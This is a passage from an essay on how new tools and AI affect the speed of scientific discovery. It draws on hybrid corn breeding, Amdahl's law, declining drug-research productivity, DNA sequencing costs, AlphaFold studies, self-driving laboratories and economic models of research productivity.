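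Hall considers the scientific community the strongest evidence against a general limit. Individual scientists forget, grow old and die, but science keeps replacing its concepts and methods, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He argues that if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can also build one that does the work of a scientific community.

A single company could run thousands of copies of an AI system, which would build tools, use them, and report their flaws. This would blur Hanson's contrast between a small team and a large community. One owner could keep the gains, as with a small team, but the copies might produce many of the small insights that Engelbart's team had to leave to the rest of the world.

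## How does automating discovery differ from automating production?

In the 1930s, American farmers began switching from ordinary corn to hybrid corn, which yielded about 15 to 20% more. No single hybrid did well everywhere, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". A method of invention yields many inventions in a field, unlike an ordinary invention, which yields one product.

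To make a hybrid, breeders first fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, keeping only the best plants. The resulting inbred lines are weak and yield little. But when a breeder crosses two unrelated lines, the offspring regain their vigour, and some do much better than the original corn.

George Shull suggested this in 1908, but nobody could produce the seed cheaply, because it had to grow on a weak inbred plant. Such plants yielded little seed, and the kernels were often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, who worked at an agricultural research station in Connecticut, proposed crossing line A with line B, crossing line C with line D, and then crossing the two vigorous offspring. With this "double cross", the seed that farmers buy grows on a strong plant.

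Breeders still had many possible crosses to search through. Twenty inbred lines give 14,535 possible double crosses, because there are 4,845 ways to choose four lines and three ways to pair up each four. Only field trials could show which crosses suited the local pests and length of summer.

This search took much longer in some regions than in others. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found that hybrids covered 10% of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but didn't reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. Seed companies started where they could sell the most seed, and most research stations in the South produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s. Once a region had good hybrids, they could spread quickly, as in Iowa, where they went from 6% of the corn land in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

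A method of invention does not have to be part of a feedback loop. Higher corn yields did not help breeders find the next good cross, except by bringing in money for research. Progress came from applying the same technique to one region after another.

### AI as a method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) apply Griliches's idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*. They distinguish AI that takes over existing tasks, such as welding cars, from AI that changes how researchers look for new things. They compare AI to glass lenses, which improved people's eyesight as spectacles but opened up new fields of science as telescopes and microscopes.

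They also ask whether a technology is useful in a few fields or in many. This gives four groups:

| | Useful in a few fields | Useful in many fields |
|---|---|---|
| Does existing tasks | Industrial robots | Robots that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars |
| Changes how people do research | Software that analyses brain scans | Deep learning |

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data to make predictions. For example, the company Atomwise trained a network to predict how molecules would act in the body, so chemists could assess molecules without making them.

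Cockburn and colleagues used keywords to sort 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 to see whether deep learning was spreading as a research tool. They put 61% under learning, 22% under robotics and 12% under symbolic systems, which follow written rules as EURISKO did. Learning papers in fields outside computer science more than doubled in the seven years after 2009. In medicine, the number rose from 231 in 2004–2006 to 516 in 2013–2015.

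These figures show that researchers in many fields adopted learning methods, but not that the methods made them more productive. A paper about a trivial use counts as much as one about a major discovery. Cockburn and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the data end before most of today's AI systems existed.

The split between learning and robotics is also less clear in the data than in the table. In chemistry, learning papers rose by half, from 325 to 490, while robotics papers nearly quadrupled, from 24 to 92. The robotics numbers are small, but robots may have been changing research in some fields too.

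### Four differences

A factory that makes screws twice as fast has twice as many useful screws, as long as people want them, but a laboratory that discovers the same drug twice still has only one drug and some extra confidence that it works. Faster discovery is therefore useful only while there is something else to find. Chip layout is a borderline case because every new chip needs a new layout, but the problem is similar each time, so a program that handles one chip can often handle the next.

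Products are also usually easier to check than discoveries. A machinist can compare a screw with its specification using a gauge, but a chemist who finds a molecule that kills cancer cells in a dish may have to wait years to learn whether it helps patients. Software can measure the wiring in a chip layout and find design-rule violations, although good engineers also consider things that the usual scores leave out. Some discoveries are very easy to check, though. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line. Automation therefore depends more on how hard a result is to check than on whether it counts as a discovery.

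Discoveries tend to get harder to make, because each one leaves one fewer to find and people tend to find the easy ones first. Production differs in that making one screw doesn't make the next one harder to make. Some discoveries make up for this difficulty by opening new fields, as the telescope did. Chip layout mostly avoids it, because each new chip needs a new layout.

Every screw takes metal and labour to make, but people can copy a discovery for almost nothing. A discovery can therefore benefit the whole world while earning its discoverer very little. Hybrid corn was an exception. Darby and Zucker, in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, point out that the seed did not propagate itself. Farmers who saved seed lost much of the extra yield, so they bought new seed every year, and seed companies had a reason to keep breeding.

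A chip layout is as easy to copy as any computer file, but it is useful only for the chip it was made for or for others that contain the same block. Even so, reusing existing blocks raised chip designers' output more than better software did, according to the semiconductor roadmap's estimate.

### The bottleneck formula

Research usually includes some steps that a new tool speeds up and others that it doesn't. Suppose that a project takes one year and that a tool makes a share s of the work m times faster. That share now takes s/m of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole project is therefore

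1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Brooks's formula for removing accidental difficulty, 1 / (1 − a), is the special case in which the tool makes its share of the work instantaneous.

| Share of the work the tool speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

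If a tool makes half the work ten times faster, the project becomes 1.8 times as fast, and no further improvement to the tool can make it more than twice as fast. The other half of the work now takes 91% of the total time, so a second tenfold improvement would speed up the project by only another 9%. A bottleneck thus lowers the return per round, k, even when the tool keeps improving at the same rate.

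The formula can underestimate the gain because it assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. Suppose a team spends five weeks simulating an engine part and another five weeks building and testing five prototypes. If simulation becomes ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 weeks, as the formula predicts. But the team could instead run twice as many simulations, which would take one week, and use the results to rule out three of the prototypes. The job would then take three weeks, which is more than three times as fast as before, although the formula sets a limit of two.

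The formula also misses work that nobody could do before. Astronomers spent no time observing Jupiter's moons before they had telescopes, so the share s was zero and the formula gives no gain.

The formula can also overestimate the gain if the faster step produces worse results. The engine team saves time only if its simulations predict how the prototypes will behave. If they don't, the team may rule out the best prototype and have to start again.

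### Why cheaper screening did not make drugs cheaper

To find a new drug, researchers usually screen many molecules against a protein or cell involved in a disease. They improve the most promising ones, test them in animals, and then run trials in patients. Most of the cost comes from candidates that fail.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes how the early steps of drug discovery have become far cheaper and faster. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of synthesis let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Since the mid-1990s, automated screening has cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein to a tenth. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure takes less than a thousandth of the labour it did fifty years earlier, and gene sequencing is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

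The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The yearly number of new drugs did not fall, but companies spent far more on each.

Drugs per dollar is only a rough measure of research productivity. Scannell warns in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that an approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s. Most new drugs are only slightly better than older ones, but a simple count gives them the same weight as a breakthrough. Research effort also rose less than spending, because researchers' wages grew faster than prices. This wage growth is much too small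 to explain a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar, but stricter standards may explain part of it.

The bottleneck formula helps explain why cheaper screening did so little good, since cheaper screening doesn't reduce the cost of a failed trial in patients. But the formula never gives a result below 1, so a bottleneck alone cannot make productivity fall, and something else must have become worse or harder.

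One explanation for the fall in productivity is that the easy discoveries are gone. Scannell and Bosley object that people often infer this from the fall itself, which is what they are trying to explain. Chemists still have a practically unlimited number of molecules to try.

Scannell puts more weight on the growing number of good, cheap drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the same drug, often for about a tenth of the price. These generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new drug for high blood pressure has to compete with excellent cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research mostly failed. Researchers have also given up some productive methods for good reasons, such as the ways doctors tried new drugs on patients in the 1950s and 1960s, which would horrify people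 today.

### How a slightly worse test can cancel a large gain in speed

Scannell and Bosley suggest that laboratory tests have become worse at predicting which drugs will work in patients. In their model, each candidate drug has a score y, which is its result in a laboratory test, and a score r, which is how well it would work in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve.

The correlation between the two scores, ρ, measures how well the test predicts the effect in patients. If ρ is 1, the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and if ρ is 0, it is no better than chance. A company chooses the candidates whose y is above some threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its r is above another. The probability that a chosen candidate succeeds is therefore

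P(y and r are both above their thresholds) / P(y is above its threshold).

Faster screening lets the company be more selective, for example by choosing the top one in 10,000 instead of the top one in 1,000. The table is a worked example of their formula and assumes that 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients.

| Candidates screened for each one chosen | ρ | Chance that the chosen one succeeds |
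|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 35% |

Screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 23% to 34%. But if ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at the same time, the chance drops to 21%, lower than at the start. If ρ falls to 0.3, even a hundredfold increase in screening does not make up for it. With a poor test, the very highest scores mostly go to candidates that happen to suit the test, and screening more candidates finds more of these.

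Across much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates. They think most people in drug research would consider a difference of 0.1 small or undetectable.

Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another example, a tenth of all candidates would succeed, and each test passes a tenth of the candidates. A single test with a ρ of 0.9 finds one successful drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a ρ of 0.6, need 70 candidates for each success, and a larger share of the candidates they pass later fail.

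Companies may not notice that a test is poor, because they usually check each test only against the next one. A test on cells looks good if it predicts what will happen in mice, even when results in mice are a poor predictor of what will happen in patients.

Scannell and Bosley argue that tests got worse while laboratories got better because researchers no longer needed the good tests once they had led to effective drugs. Animal tests for drugs against bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted well, so researchers used them to find drugs that worked. Those drugs later became cheap generics, which left little reason to keep using the tests. Researchers moved on to diseases with poor tests and kept using those tests because they had nothing better. A good test for a disease therefore loses much of its value once it has led to a cure, unlike a good lathe, which is still useful after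 it has cut a screw.

The model shows that a small loss of accuracy could have cancelled large gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened. Nobody has a long record of ρ. Measuring it precisely would mean giving patients many candidate drugs, including ones that had failed the test. Drugs were more likely to fail in trials by the 2010s than in the 1970s, which fits the explanation. But failures would also have risen, even with equally accurate tests, if companies had moved to diseases for which fewer candidates work.

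Better tests would help in either case, but companies have a weak incentive to develop them. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it develops a better test and uses it to find a new way to treat a disease, competitors can learn from the first successful trial and pursue the same approach with their own molecules. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, according to Scannell, although nearly everyone involved thought the cell and animal tests behind them were inadequate.

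### Drug research since 2010

The long decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year. It approved 46 in 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, and between 37 and 55 in each of the four years before, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*.

Many of the newer drugs are for rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. Scannell attributes the rise in approvals partly to better prediction. Genetic methods let researchers identify patients whose illness has the same simple cause, then develop a test that reproduces that cause. Approvals rose where prediction had improved, which supports the idea that ρ matters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies had other reasons to work on rare diseases, such as high prices and legal incentives.

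Drugs have become more expensive to develop even as approvals have increased. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts large companies' average cost of developing a drug, from discovery to launch, at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. The cost rose 2.2-fold, while American consumer prices rose by about half. *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs* (Moran, 2025) gives Deloitte's figure for 2024 as $2.23 billion, so the cost rose by about 20% from 2024 to 2025.

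Forecast returns on drug research have risen, mainly because of new drugs for obesity and diabetes. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) forecasts a yearly return of 7.0% on the research spending of 20 large companies, up from 5.9% a year earlier. Without these drugs, the forecast return fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. A few very successful drugs can therefore make research more profitable even while the average drug costs more to discover and develop.

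Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, a 2026 press release, reports that AI has not yet cut research costs or sped up drug development across the industry, and that it is probably adding to the cost of each drug. Deloitte sells advice on using AI, so it has an interest in telling companies to use it differently. Drugs often take ten years or more to develop, so most of those approved in 2025 were already in development before today's AI systems existed. The number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what these systems can do.

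If the model is right, AI's effect will depend on which step it improves. A system that proposes more molecules adds candidates, while one that better predicts how patients will respond raises ρ. In the worked example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 does about as much good as screening ten times as many molecules. In 2023 Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because the diseases with poor tests also have poor data for an AI system to learn from. Better data from patients would weaken that objection.

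## How much do new instruments and automated laboratories speed up science?

Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in 1610 because he had a telescope, not because a theory had led him to look for them. Price (1984) argued in *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science* that science often advances this way, with the instrument or laboratory technique coming before the theory.

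In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes a feedback loop in which science helps people make better devices, and some of those devices become tools for scientists. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800, for example, gave chemists a steady electric current, which Humphry Davy used in 1807 to isolate potassium and sodium.

Such examples show that instruments matter, but not how much, because historians write about instruments that led to discoveries, such as the telescope, more than about those that found nothing. The effect is easier to study in DNA sequencing, because its costs are on record and some of its results were used in later sequencing machines.

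### How DNA sequences improved DNA sequencing

A sequencer reads the order of the four chemical bases in a piece of DNA. In the method Frederick Sanger published in 1977, an enzyme called a polymerase copies the DNA many times. The mixture contains some altered bases that stop the copying wherever the enzyme adds one, so the copies end at different points. Sorting the copies by length and noting which base ends each one gives the sequence.

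Laboratories liked to use Taq polymerase, which comes from a hot-spring bacterium and survives repeated heating. But Taq rarely added the stopping bases to DNA, while the polymerase of a virus called T7 added them readily. In 1995 Stanley Tabor and Charles Richardson of Harvard Medical School traced the difference to a single amino acid in the enzyme's long chain. They could line up the enzymes' matching parts and swap them because scientists had already sequenced the genes. Giving Taq and a related bacterial enzyme the T7 version of that amino acid reduced their bias against the stopping bases by a factor of 250 to 8,000. Suppliers then sold modified Taq for the sequencing machines of the 1990s.

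The machines that replaced Sanger's method around 2008 used earlier sequences in another way. Illumina's machines read millions of DNA fragments at once by copying each one a coloured base at a time and photographing the colours. At first they read only about 35 bases per fragment, far too few to piece together a human genome from scratch. But the Human Genome Project had already produced a reference genome, so software could look up where each fragment belonged.

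The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has data from 2001 onward on the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the series.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 95% |
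| October 2015 | $1,245 | 55% |
| May 2022 | about $525 | 12% |

These figures include labour, chemicals and machines, but not the development of new machines or the work of finding out what a sequence means.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 180,000-fold in 21 years, but the pattern does not look like a loop that keeps speeding up. The steepest fall came when laboratories changed to a new kind of machine, which also relied on advances in cameras, chemistry and computing. After 2015 the fall slowed sharply, although scientists had far more sequences to learn from than before. Weak competition may explain part of the slowdown, since Illumina dominated the market. In 2022 a rival, Ultima Genomics, announced a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $100. The return per round, k, was above zero, because sequences improved sequencers, but we can't tell from these costs how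 large it was.

### Tools that arrived suddenly

Cheap sequencing also gave scientists in other fields more data to work with. To measure a tool's effect on research, economists look for events that suddenly made the tool available for reasons unrelated to the research. Comparing scientists who use the tool with those who don't is not enough, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

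In November 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a cheap video-game accessory that tracked players' movements. Within days, hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Researchers could now use it in place of motion-sensing equipment that had been expensive and hard to operate. Florenta Teodoridis had already used the launch to study how research teams form. In a 2020 paper, she and Jeffrey Furman compared computer scientists' and electrical engineers' work before the launch with their work after it. Researchers produced more ideas after the launch, and these were more varied and further from their earlier work. The effects were stronger among people who had not previously published on motion sensing.

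Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied how easier access to an existing tool affected research. DuPont held patents on methods of engineering mice for research, and its terms made some of the mice hard for academics to use. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that removed many of these restrictions. The economists compared research that built on the affected mice with research that built on other engineered mice. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of work, and it did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created.

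In both cases, the tool changed who did the research and what they studied, as well as how much they produced, so a count of papers would leave out much of its effect.

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a larger example. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By contrast, a protein's amino acid sequence can be read from DNA, and cheap sequencing has produced hundreds of millions of these sequences. AlphaFold compares related sequences from many organisms to infer which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. Google DeepMind released its first 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

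In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) examined 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than others in structural biology, and their proteins were less similar to known ones. But they published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report.

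Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by their earlier records, but warn that they can't establish cause and effect. They also counted citing AlphaFold as using it, which probably overstates how much researchers relied on it.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, instead counted the structures that all scientists deposited in the main public database between 2017 and early 2024, which came to 61,638 after removing duplicates. The rate barely changed after AlphaFold's release. Both results can be right if the most active researchers were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that they were. Their total is better evidence about the field as a whole because it doesn't depend on separating users from non-users. But AlphaFold could still have helped without raising the rate if the remaining structures were becoming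 harder to solve.

Scientists had good reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a scientist may need its shape when a drug is attached.

AlphaFold made some experiments to determine protein structures easier. In X-ray crystallography, scientists shine X-rays through a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, scientists used this shortcut to solve just under half of the structures with no known relative. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points because they could start from AlphaFold's prediction instead.

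Hill and Stein also studied other protein research, such as work on proteins' functions and roles in disease. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% of the proteins in their database already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little for those and a great deal for the rest. Before the release, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the proteins without a structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. This measures a change in the direction of research, which could have happened without growth in total research on proteins if scientists simply moved from one group to the other.

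Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs is essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. With AlphaFold's help, the team proposed that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and then confirmed this in experiments. Nobody had known that one of the three, Tmem81, played a part in reproduction.

There was no similar rise in early tests of possible drugs on the newly predicted proteins, though the estimate is imprecise. Hill and Stein suggest that drug researchers first need to know what a protein does in a disease, which they cannot learn from its shape alone.

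### Robot scientists

People still have to run the experiments when they use AlphaFold, but a self-driving laboratory automates that step as well. Software chooses an experiment, robots perform it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

The first well-known system of this kind was Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009 in *The Automation of Science*. Adam studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes but did not know which genes coded for them. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them, and measured how well the strains grew with different nutrients.

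| System | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Tested 20 ideas about yeast genes and found support for 12 new ones | Built the model of yeast that Adam reasoned from, restocked its supplies, and repeated key experiments by hand |
| Eve, 2015 | Screened chemicals for possible drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases, and chose which to test further | Chose the diseases and designed the yeast cells used in the tests |
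| Mobile robot at Liverpool, 2020 | Ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as good at producing hydrogen from water as the first ones | Chose the ingredients it could combine |
| CRESt at MIT, 2025 | Explored over 900 chemical recipes and found a fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium | Set the goal and dealt with faults, which the system helped to identify |
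| OpenAI's GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory, 2026 | Tested over 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and cut the cost by 40% | Prepared and loaded chemicals and oversaw the procedures |

In each of these cases, people chose the problem and a measure of success, and the machines searched among options people had supplied. This can save a lot of work, but the results don't show how much faster a whole field would move. Ginkgo's laboratory, for example, improved the production of one protein, and the same mixture might not help as much with others.

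The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows what can go wrong when a laboratory automates the checking of results as well as the experiments. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. People supplied the targets with the help of computer predictions. The A-Lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and used X-rays to identify the products.

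Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The targets were ordered compounds, in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, but about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known disordered compounds, in which the metals are mixed at random over the same positions. The software had not properly accounted for this disorder. Ceder replied that a person could analyse the data better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The A-Lab did show that robots could make many powders quickly, which is a real achievement, but the claim of discovery depended on the automated analysis, which was the weakest step.

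Many experiments still can't be automated. James Zou of Stanford told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that today's systems are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many scientists.

### More papers, narrower topics

Scientists who write more papers with the help of AI do not necessarily discover more. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI identified 310,957 of them. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

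Much of that threefold gap probably reflects which scientists adopt AI. Hao and colleagues found an advantage even among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. The much smaller 2.5% gain among AlphaFold users comes from comparing researchers with similar records, though it covers only one tool.

To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar numbers. Each paper is then a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from their average point, c, to the paper furthest from it:

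knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that scientists were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work.

The 4.63% is the difference in range between AI papers and other papers. It does not mean science as a whole has narrowed by that amount, since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If AI research keeps its narrower range as it grows, science as a whole could become narrower too.

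Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) also found a similar pattern in *When AI Meets Science*, which analysed a larger collection of 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024. Research that used AI was concentrated in fewer topics, and in most fields journals retracted it more often. Some of those retractions could reflect closer scrutiny of a fashionable method.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most where data are already plentiful, which pulls research towards well-studied topics. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, drawing scientists towards neglected proteins, perhaps because it supplied information about them that had been lacking.

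More capable AI may change the pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas, while highly capable AI encourages them to explore. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems could generate and compare far more theories than people can. Hao and colleagues mostly studied years before such systems existed, so their results are weak evidence against this possibility.

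### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2025 essay, *Could AI Slow Science?*, that AI might slow scientific progress. They doubt that a shortage of papers is holding science back, because the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress. If scientists already struggle to check and absorb new work, producing more of it could make the problem worse. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

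Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about errors, commonly leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes an AI model look more accurate than it is. In a 2023 paper, they listed 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. Another concern is that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could improve their predictions by adding more circles to the model, without getting closer to the truth.

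Scientists have reasons to use AI even if it does not improve their work, because careers in science reward speed and volume. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

These arguments show how AI could slow science, but not that it has. The most direct evidence of what scientists have noticed comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

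About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI tools. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. That could make the average saving too high. It is less clear why this would make scientists report longer backlogs, so that finding may be more reliable.

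As with drug screening, a longer list of candidates helps little unless scientists can pick out the good ones. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not measured the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help scientists rank them.

The speed of science also depends on which projects scientists choose. Most of the scientists said AI had made research in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true if AI makes ideas from other fields easier to find and routine projects quicker to finish.

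Expectations for AI in science are much higher than the evidence so far supports. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages concerned reading and writing, neither of which removes the need for experiments.

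Research should speed up first where scientists can test ideas entirely on a computer. AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, where software can check formal proofs. To check a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

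## Have these feedback loops made technical progress accelerate?

Computer chips are the best place to look for self-sustaining acceleration, because engineers use each generation to develop the next. Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years and no faster, even as research effort rose 18-fold.

Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. If that had been true of chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort would have raised the growth rate by the same factor, and transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. Bloom and colleagues found similar gaps between effort and growth in nearly every field they examined.

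| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Rose 5-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Rose 11-fold | Fell 4-fold |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
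| Survival of heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | Rose 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| Sales of 469 American firms | Three decades | Rose 4-fold | Fell 9-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |

Cotton is the one exception, and only when the count includes research on weedkillers and pesticides. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of published clinical trials and progress by years of life saved. The gain per cancer trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier for a while before it gets harder.

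The figures for firms are weaker evidence, because sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Still, research productivity rose in only 12% of those 469 firms.

Research productivity could fall in every field without falling overall if people kept opening new fields, as they did in moving from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole US economy, where research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by almost half. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed. This estimate is rough because the measure of effort includes spending on music, books and films and leaves out research in other countries.

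### Adding tools to the growth equation

Falling research productivity does not mean that better tools were useless. To see how the two fit together, it helps to give tools their own place in the equation that economists use for research:

dA/dt = (L × A^θ)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is human research effort. The other letters are fixed numbers:

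- θ is the help that tools give. If θ is 0.5, chips that are 100 times better make each researcher 10 times as effective.
- λ is the return to added effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is the strength of diminishing returns. The higher it is, the faster research gets harder as the technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

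growth rate = L^λ × A^(θλ − β)

Suppose L stays fixed, so only A changes. If θλ is greater than β, the exponent of A is positive and growth speeds up as the technology improves. If they are equal, growth is steady. If θλ is smaller, growth slows, although the technology keeps improving.

Economists often combine λ and β into one number, r = λ/β. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes the technology r% better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r to study a case in which AI systems do all the research and the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the technology. In that case θ is 1, and growth accelerates if r is above 1.

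In general, growth accelerates if the return per round, k = θr, is above 1. A 1% improvement in the technology makes research θ% more effective, which eventually improves the technology by a further θr%.

### How strong was the loop in chips?

With continuous compounding, which the equation uses, the 41% yearly growth in transistor counts becomes about 35%. Research effort grew by about 7% a year. Because growth stayed steady, the boost from rising effort must have exactly offset the drag from diminishing returns, after allowing for the help from tools:

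λ × 7% = (β − θλ) × 35%

Dividing both sides by λ × 35% gives 0.2 = 1/r − θ, and therefore

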